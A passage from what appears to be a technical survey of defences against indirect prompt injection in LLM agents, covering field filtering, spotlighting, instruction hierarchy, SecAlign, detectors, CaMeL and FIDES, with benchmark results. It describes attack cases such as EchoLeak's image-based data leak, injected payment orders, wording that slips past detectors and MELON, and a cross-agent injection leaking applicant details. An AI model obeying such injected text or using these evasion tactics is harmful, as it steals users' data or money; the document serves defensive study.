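The rate fell mainly because the agent often finished before it reached the injection. The planned tasks did not include a fourth or fifth call. Among the runs that reached the injection, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. There were too few runs to determine whether an agent becomes more resistant as it works.

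Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the injected instruction. In the 20 runs with the injection at the first position, it called no tools in 9 and at least one in the other 11. Both models are small and now old, so the pattern is more useful than the rates.

Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first result, since 67% of the successful attacks were placed there. But that share depends on the experiment, which placed the same number of injections at each position, whereas a real attacker will choose a field the task needs. In the file scenarios, 3 of 4 attacks succeeded at the second position and 2 of 4 at the first, because the agent usually had to find a file before reading it. In the mailbox, the first call might be a search that returns subjects, and the second might return the body. A task that needs only the subjects would then never expose the agent to an injection in the body.

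### Filtering individual fields

The most dependable filter is to leave a field out, as the agent in the mailbox example did when it requested only the sender, date and amount. If the API always returns the whole record, the developer's program can remove the unneeded fields before the model sees them. The program should also decide which fields the task may use, because a model that can request more may follow an instruction in the subject to fetch the body.

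Length limits are a weaker defense. The malicious title in the tests on Cline's agent was about 200 characters, so a limit of a few hundred would have let it through. A 40-character limit would stop many attacks, but it would also cut off ordinary email subjects, so it works better for names and identifiers. Attackers could still try to spread an instruction over several short fields, a problem Seip and colleagues identified with short values on screens.

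Replacing free text with an item from a fixed list is a much stronger defense. A bug-report form can ask the sender to choose "crash", "display problem" or "other", so an agent that counts reports by type doesn't need to read a description. If people have already written descriptions, a separate model can sort them into the same categories. An injection may still make that model choose the wrong category, but the main agent receives only the category.

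A detector looks for text that resembles an injection. Separate fields make this easier because software can judge each string by what its field normally contains. A web address and a command are suspicious in a person's name but ordinary in an email, where people often ask for things. The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's detector because it was worded like a request to a colleague, and Invariant Labs says many detectors also miss attacks like the one on GitHub.

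A detector can still be useful alongside other controls. Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter with a check on every tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped every harmful action in their tests by blocking it or sending it to a person for review. The combination interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary tasks. The researchers designed the defence for their own benchmark and warn against treating the result as a general guarantee.

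### When the task needs the text

The main objection to field-level filtering is that many tasks need the field that may contain injected instructions. In one test from *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day and wants a summary of each description, while the calendar tool's result contains an injected instruction to send an email. The agent could count the appointments without reading the descriptions, but it has to read them to summarise them. Sorting bug reports and answering mail raise the same problem.

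Filtering out free-text fields works best for tasks that don't depend on the text, such as checking an invoice's total or finding a free hour in a calendar. This is a serious limit, because people often want an agent to read text for them. For those tasks, the developer has to restrict what the agent can do after reading. Some systems go further and keep the text away from the model that plans the actions.

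A model can write a summary without tools that send messages or change files. But removing those tools may not be enough to prevent data leaks, because EchoLeak got data out through an image in Copilot's answer even though Copilot couldn't send email. The application should therefore show the summary as plain text, without clickable links or images that load automatically.

Replying to an email is harder because the agent has to read a stranger's text and then send something. The program can fix the recipient as the original sender, which prevents the agent from forwarding data to anyone else. But if that sender is the attacker, the reply can carry the stolen data. The agent should therefore have access only to that email and the few records needed to answer it, and the user should read the reply before it is sent.

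## Training and marking that teach a model to ignore instructions in data

When a task requires the agent to read a stranger's email, the developer can't filter out the text that might carry an injection. The developer can either try to make the model treat that text purely as information or run a detector over it first, but both approaches depend on a model's judgement.

Researchers built most of these defences for text, and the defences require the untrusted part of the input to be identified. In a structured API response, the `body` of Norvale's email is a separate field that comes from outside, so the program can wrap, encode or label that string before passing it to the model. A screenshot of the same mailbox gives the program no separate string to mark.

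### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
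- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so Norvale's email would begin "Dear^customer,^thank^you".
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

Hines and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them with no defence in place, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers advised against plain delimiters, because an attacker who knows the marker can type it too. The models date from 2023 and the attacks were simple, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

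Google later tried a variant on Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's wording. That is less reassuring than the intended explanation, that the model uses the markers to recognize where the text came from. The researchers expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

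Spotlighting doesn't transfer well to screenshots. To put marks between the words of untrusted text, the program would first have to find that text in the image and work out who wrote it. A border around the whole image would mark the user's own mail and the "Send" button as untrusted too.

### Ranking messages by source

The instruction hierarchy is the ranking of sources that AI companies train into their models. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones.

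For injections in web pages, the training worked like this:

1. The researchers took examples in which a model searches the web and answers a question.
2. A second model, rewarded for confusing the first, inserted instructions into the search results.
3. The first model trained on the original answer, as if the inserted text were not there.

A model trained only on conflicting instructions might learn to ignore users altogether. So the researchers also split harmless requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts with different ranks and trained the model to follow every part.

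GPT-3.5 Turbo became more resistant on every main safety test. It also resisted injections from tools other than the browser, even though the training had not included any. But it refused more of the harmless requests that the researchers had designed to look like attacks.

OpenAI continued this work in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks generated during training. The model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

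The ranking also makes labelling mistakes more serious. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to whatever carries a privileged label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. Cline's workflow did not meet this requirement when it pasted strangers' issue titles into the developers' own prompt.

Wallace and colleagues trained only on text. The system prompt they wrote for comparison ranked instructions in images above text from tools. That ranking would give a screenshot of a hostile page more authority than the same page fetched as text, though it might suit a photo the user uploads.

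Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) tested whether the ranking carries over to images in *Seeing Through Conflicts*. They trained two small Qwen models on 7,192 examples in which the user's request fitted or broke a rule in the system message. The requests in a training set were all text, all pictures of text, or a mixture of the two. One test split a harmful request between a picture and a text message. With only a safety prompt, the smaller model complied in 27.0% of cases. The rate fell to 11.2% after text-only training, 7.4% after image-only training and 5.4% after mixed training.

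The ranking therefore transfers in part, but the attacker in that test was the user, and the training pictures contained only clean black text. The method also gives the whole picture a single rank, while a mailbox screenshot mixes content from several sources. An agent can't ignore every instruction on a screen either, because a form's request for a date is also an instruction.

### Separate slots for instructions and data

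In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to build something like a parameterised query for language models. A program places the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate slots, marks the boundary with reserved tokens, and removes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens. They also trained the model on examples with an extra instruction in the data slot, which the correct answer ignores.

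Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97% on an undefended Llama model.

*StruQ* rewards the right answer but never shows the model which answer to avoid. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added that. Suppose the instruction is to give a recipe, the data is "omelette", and the attacker has added a question about the origins of yoga. Each training example then has three parts: the full input *x*, a good answer *y_w* that gives the recipe, and a bad answer *y_l* that discusses yoga. Training minimises this loss:

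$$
L = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(g_w - g_l)}\right), \qquad g_i = \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)
$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The terms *g_w* and *g_l* measure how much more likely the good and bad answers, respectively, have become since training began, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to give the recipe, or less likely to discuss yoga. Training with this loss brought the success rate of GCG and similar attacks below 10% in most tests.

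SecAlign training made larger models much worse at ordinary tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's office tasks before the training and only 6.2% after it. The planted instruction had nearly always come last in the training data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's own request. The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and used the model's own answers as training examples. The new version completed 84.5% of tasks, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. On another test, GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

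All three methods need the software to put untrusted material in its own slot. A tool result fits easily, but a screenshot has to go in whole, along with everything else on the screen. Image attacks also remain a problem. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes an attack that adds one line of text to an image and rewords that line after each failure. Chen and colleagues report that the attack worked against a Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign training.

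### Detectors for text and for screenshots

A detector scores each input, and the program blocks inputs that score above a threshold. For structured API responses, the detector is often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks, which can check each tool result separately. Another kind of detector, called a probe, reads the agent's internal activations while the agent processes the input. Some laboratories publish attack success rates with and without probes.

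Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built a detector for screenshots, released in April. It makes two checks:

- It measures how much the sharpness of brightness changes varies across the image. Ordinary pages vary a lot, and Du and colleagues found that pages with injections tended to be smoother.
- It inverts the colours of nearly white areas to bring out faint text, runs text recognition on both versions, and looks for phrases such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link.

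On average, SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images. The best of five detectors designed for text caught 29% of attacks when run on text extracted from the same screenshots, and the other four caught 7% or less.

SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, which would be a problem in practice. If the errors were independent, an agent that takes 20 screenshots per task would get at least one false alarm in about 95% of harmless tasks. The true figure is probably lower because screens within a task resemble each other. The smoothness check also seems poorly suited to catching an injection in a single forum comment, because one comment hardly changes the page as a whole.

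### Why an AUC of 0.998 can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged, across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. SnapGuard's AUC was 0.742, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

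*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, June 2026) shows how a much better score can mislead. The researchers trained a probe on a small Qwen model as it went through recorded web tasks, some with a banner containing a malicious instruction. The probe distinguished screens with the banner from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the banner with others of the same size in the same place.

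| Banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe couldn't distinguish a malicious instruction from gibberish. It had apparently learned to detect banners with text, so it might also stop an agent at every cookie notice. The 0.718 is some evidence that it detected a difference between malicious and harmless instructions, but there were only 20 test tasks and five harmless instructions.

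The same kind of probe scored 0.705 on injections in accessibility trees and 0.771 on injections in tool results. A simple classifier that used only four numbers, including the length of the input, scored 1.000 because every attacked input was longer than its clean version. When the researchers compared the attacks with harmless additions of similar length, the probe usually gave the harmless text the higher score.

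AUC also doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. At the Common Crawl survey's rate of eight injected pages per million, a detector that catches 66% of attacks and flags 9% of harmless pages would raise about 17,000 false alarms for every attack it caught. The ratio would be much lower for an inbox that someone is deliberately attacking.

### The Attacker Moves Second

A fixed set of attacks can't show what happens when an attacker revises the text after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks revised in this way. Ten were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers.

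The automated attacks generated texts, tried them on the defended system, and used those that came closest to working to write the next batch. These attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
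|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks part of the input with delimiters | above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains with separate slots | succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains on good and bad answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | text classifiers | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | text classifier | 71% |
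| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. The successful attacks exploited how each defence worked. Those on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's goal as a necessary first step in the user's task, so repeating that task didn't help. Those on StruQ often imitated a system message. The text that got past MELON included an instruction to behave innocently if the model was only summarising. Many texts that passed the classifiers looked like ordinary office rules.

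These rates measure how often the researchers could find a working attack with ample computing power and many tries, not how often the next malicious email will succeed. The attack on the classifiers also had access to their confidence scores, which an outside attacker usually wouldn't have. The defences faced different tests, so their rates are not directly comparable. The researchers describe the spotlighting they tested as using delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

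Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed list of attacks doesn't carry over to new ones, and that the attacks should adapt during training. *SecPO* (2026) adapts them by having an attacker model generate several injections at each step. The model in training responds to them, a judge model scores the responses, and training uses the most effective injection. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

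### The same attack as text and as an image

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found that models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image than the same instruction as text. They attribute this to training, where models learn to follow instructions that are almost all text. As a defence, they converted every tool result into an image of its text before the model read it.

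They tested the defence with two automated adaptive attacks and 144 hours of work by seven experts. They then tried every attack text they had found on all six models, both as text and as an image. The table shows the share of AgentDojo banking cases in which at least one attack worked.

| Model | As text | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
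| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

On every model, the attacks worked more often as text than as images, which is evidence against the claim that structured access is safer. The difference was small for the two most resistant models. The images contained only tool results, with no interface to operate, so the experiment doesn't directly compare API agents with screen agents.

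The advantage of images may not last. After Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They expect training for screen use to have a similar effect. Their defence doesn't protect screenshots, where the attacker's text is already part of an image. It also reduced the share of coding tasks solved by 9 to 10 percentage points for two of three models, because these tasks depend on reading every character correctly.

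### What a low success rate can promise

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that failed once may keep failing and an attacker can reuse one that worked. An attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 users whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it would compromise about 100 agents.

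A measured attack success rate applies only to the model and attacks tested, and to an attacker with similar time and information. Attacks that nobody has tried may succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that testing can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust.

Training and detectors are still worth using. They stop careless attacks and make others harder to carry out, which may be enough for an agent that summarises newsletters and can do little harm. Neither guarantees that data will be kept separate from instructions, as a parameterised query does. An agent that can pay invoices needs limits enforced by software outside the model, so that they hold even when an injection succeeds.

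## Typed values and a separate planner as an enforced boundary

Training and detectors rely on a model to recognise an injection. An enforced boundary instead uses ordinary software to stop outside data from changing what the agent does. The software uses none of the attacker's text to determine which actions the agent may take, and it blocks all other actions. The text may still fool a model that reads it, but that model cannot act on it.

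Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to meet this standard, so their designs give up some tasks in return for security.

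### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, who split the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and can call nothing. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between them. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

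1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model asks the controller to display it.

If the email contains an order to delete the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads the order, and that model has no delete function. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model in only one case, when the output has to be one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that it is before passing it on.

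Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary on the screen to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more basic gap. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and has the quarantined model extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its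 plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by recording the provenance of every value. The privileged model, here called the planner, writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs this program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). In Bob's case, the policy could allow the email only if the address came from a trusted source, and otherwise ask the user.

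### Paying Norvale's invoice

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from Norvale Paper. The invoicing add-on is missing this time, so the amount appears only in the body of the email. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes this program:

```python
payee = get_saved_payee("Norvale Paper")
message = find_latest_email(sender=payee.email)
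amount = ask_quarantined_model(
    "What total is due?", message.body, output=float)
send_money(recipient=payee.account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first two lines and tags the email as untrusted. The quarantined model reads the body and returns 1,840.00. The interpreter would reject anything that wasn't a number, and it tags this number as derived from the email. Before running the last line, it runs the payment policy. The account number came from the user's list of payees, and the amount from the email.

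Suppose the body also contains an order to pay 5,000 to a different account. The planner finished its program before anyone opened the email, so the order can't add a payment. The order may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a number, not an account.

A false amount can still get through, because the injection could make the quarantined model return 9,840.00, which is a valid number. Whether the agent pays it depends on the policy. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules bars any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. That rule would stop the false payment, but also the correct one unless the user approved it. A rule that checks only the recipient would let the agent overpay Norvale by 8,000. A stranger gains little from this because the money goes to Norvale's saved account, but a dishonest supplier would profit. A spending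 limit or a comparison with the original order would catch the larger errors.

Nikolić and colleagues call this a data-flow attack and distinguish two forms. An attacker can corrupt a single value, for instance by making the quarantined model report that a bug is critical when it isn't. The attacker can also try to skew a total drawn from many items, such as a product's reviews. If the quarantined model processes each review separately, the attacker has to control a large share of them to shift the result reliably.

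### FIDES and the stricter label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's FIDES, which enforces a similar boundary in a different way. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time and receives the results, but FIDES replaces the risky parts with variable names. Every value has two labels. One marks the value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it.

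When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter label. For trust this means that anything mixed with untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, only people who could read both inputs may read the result:

$$
T \sqcup U = U, \qquad \{A, B, C\} \sqcup \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}
$$

The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

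The planner's conversation has a label too. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, every later action the planner proposes counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides a field only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. In Norvale's record, the planner could still see the `id` that the mail service assigned, with variable names in place of the `subject` and `body` values. If the whole record had a single label, FIDES would hide the `id` as well.

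FIDES combines two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it is based on trusted data. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it limits what that message can reveal.

### Why a number can pass where a sentence cannot

Hiding all the text from the planner causes trouble when its next step depends on what the text says. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is a request and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

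A yes or no, like the typed fields in an API response, has no room for an instruction. The attacker may be able to flip the answer, but that only selects between two outcomes the planner already provided for. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers at the bottom, fixed lists above them and strings at the top. It adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse an untrusted string.

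Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025). The quarantined model may pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a fixed list.

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. It then uses the median of each, so one malicious review has little effect.
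- A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots from the other person's email.
- A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, along with file numbers and line numbers that show where to look.

No attack succeeded in any of the three cases. Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from their threat model, so this result doesn't cover a wrong score or a misleading line number.

They also cap the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence in character codes. A single unbounded number could in principle do the same, so a score from 0 to 10 is safer than an arbitrary integer.

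A series of short answers gives the attacker more influence than any one of them. Ten yes-or-no answers can select among 1,024 (2¹⁰) paths through a program. This matters little if every path is harmless, but if the user asks the agent to pay any invoice marked as a final reminder, the supplier's text determines whether the agent pays. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a breach, because the attacker can only choose among actions already in the plan.

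Tags on the arguments alone can miss an untrusted email's influence on a payment. The payee and amount might both come from the user's records, even though the email determined whether to pay at all. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which formalises agents of this kind, concludes that tags which follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some plans. The interpreter also has to mark a call as untrusted when an untrusted answer led to it.

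In the extreme case, steering gives the attacker control over nearly everything the agent does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner, which never read the file, wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so the file's author could choose any of them. With CaMeL's policies switched off, an injection in the file succeeded in two runs.

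### Six patterns for narrower agents

Some agents don't need an interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, from a simple menu to the CaMeL approach, and apply them to ten kinds of application, including a booking assistant and a chatbot for medication leaflets.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | nothing through the results |
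| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | alter the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model call handles each document and returns, say, yes or no | get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | corrupt an extracted value |
| Code, then execute | the plan is a program, as in CaMeL | alter the content of a planned email |
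| Context minimisation | the software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | affect the first step, such as a database query |

The last pattern deals with an untrusted user, for example someone who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount. The other five are relevant here, and in each the developer gives up flexibility to get a guarantee. The action selector is the least flexible. It would suit an assistant that opens the right settings page but not one that pays invoices from emails.

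### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers have mostly tested these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the chat program Slack. The original version, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker, and places the injection where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a program rather than a model determines whether the attack worked by checking the state of the simulated accounts.

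Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to run FIDES and a basic agent, with and without policy checks. They labelled their own copy of the benchmark and used the most effective of its standard attacks. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after they removed cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
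|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies account for the zeros, because without them the FIDES planner could bring untrusted text into its own conversation and carry on as usual. Hiding the text in variables mainly makes the agent more useful, since the basic agent with the same policies could do far less in three of the four environments. FIDES with policies completed an average of 50% of tasks across the environments with GPT-4o and 61% with OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning. These tests didn't include typed release, so they don't show how well it works.

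The removed cases show how much depends on the definition of an attack. One goal was to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because the recommendation changes only the text of the answer and neither triggers an action nor reveals a secret.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the bank environment, with 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its labels. Some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish, so the totals differ.

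| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 0 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

With so few tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of roughly 20 percentage points or more, so Randori's apparent lead over CaMeL without policies means little. The drop in completion with CaMeL's policies is more credible because it appeared with both models.

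Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack. In 97, the attack needs a tool call that a legitimate plan for the task would never contain, so separating the planner from the data is normally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 test the tags and policies. An agent's near-zero score on AgentDojo may therefore be due mostly to the two-model design.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran newer models in October 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under an orchestrator, which receives the user's request and assigns the work. All the agents ran CaMeL without data policies, and the researchers tested each model against 949 attacks.

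| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks without an added defense, so those attacks are no longer very informative about the strongest models. Zero successful attacks is still a stronger result for CaMeL than for a model that relies on training, because an attacker may well fool GPT-5.5 by rewording the injection but can't use rewording to add a tool call to a program that CaMeL's planner has already written.

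### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in that test all used the same route. For example, an orchestrator might ask a database agent for a list of job applicants, have its quarantined model summarise the list, and tell a messaging agent to send the summary to Julie. The orchestrator's planner never reads the summary, but the interpreter pastes it into the request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats the whole request as coming from the user. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, an instruction hidden in the database made the messaging agent also email the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent was secure on its own.

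Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into a message that may not depend on any tool result and a set of variables that the receiving planner can't read. The variables keep their tags when they are passed between agents. The attack success rate fell to zero on every model. The design works like a parameterised query between agents, and the interpreter enforces it. If the receiving agent doesn't use the protocol, the guarantee no longer holds once the request reaches that agent.

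### Lost usefulness and the approvals it saves

The main objection is that these agents finish fewer tasks, partly because CaMeL's planner has to write code for a response it will never read, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the response and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of every tool's return format before CaMeL performed reasonably. An API with a published schema already provides this description, which is an advantage of structured access.

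On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered performance by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* replies that the usual comparison is unfair because benchmarks let undefended agents act freely, while in practice many of them ask the user to approve every consequential action. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action would break a policy. The researchers, most at Microsoft, ran AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and counted the approvals needed across all completed tasks. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can plan around them.

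| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

I find this reply persuasive for agents that would otherwise need constant approval, but it doesn't help a user who was happy to let the agent run unsupervised.

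Users should also be less likely to approve requests out of habit when there are fewer of them. Prudentia can reduce the number further by asking the user to endorse a piece of data once. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email instead of approving each action separately. This is less tedious but riskier, because the user vouches for everything in the email, including text that is hard to see, and any injection in it gains the user's authority.

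### Someone has to write the policies

The CaMeL paper concedes that users have to specify security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires this of ordinary users.

A few rules can cover many tools. Costa and colleagues used three generic policies for 27 AgentDojo tools. Choosing the labels is harder. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real developer doesn't have a list of future attacks. If the developer mistakenly marks calendar titles as trusted, the software will also trust any text an attacker puts in a title.

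A policy that checks one call at a time also can't express some rules, such as one requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. If some path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner and requests a new plan. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs. A language model can help translate a rule from English into formal logic, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be.

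### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

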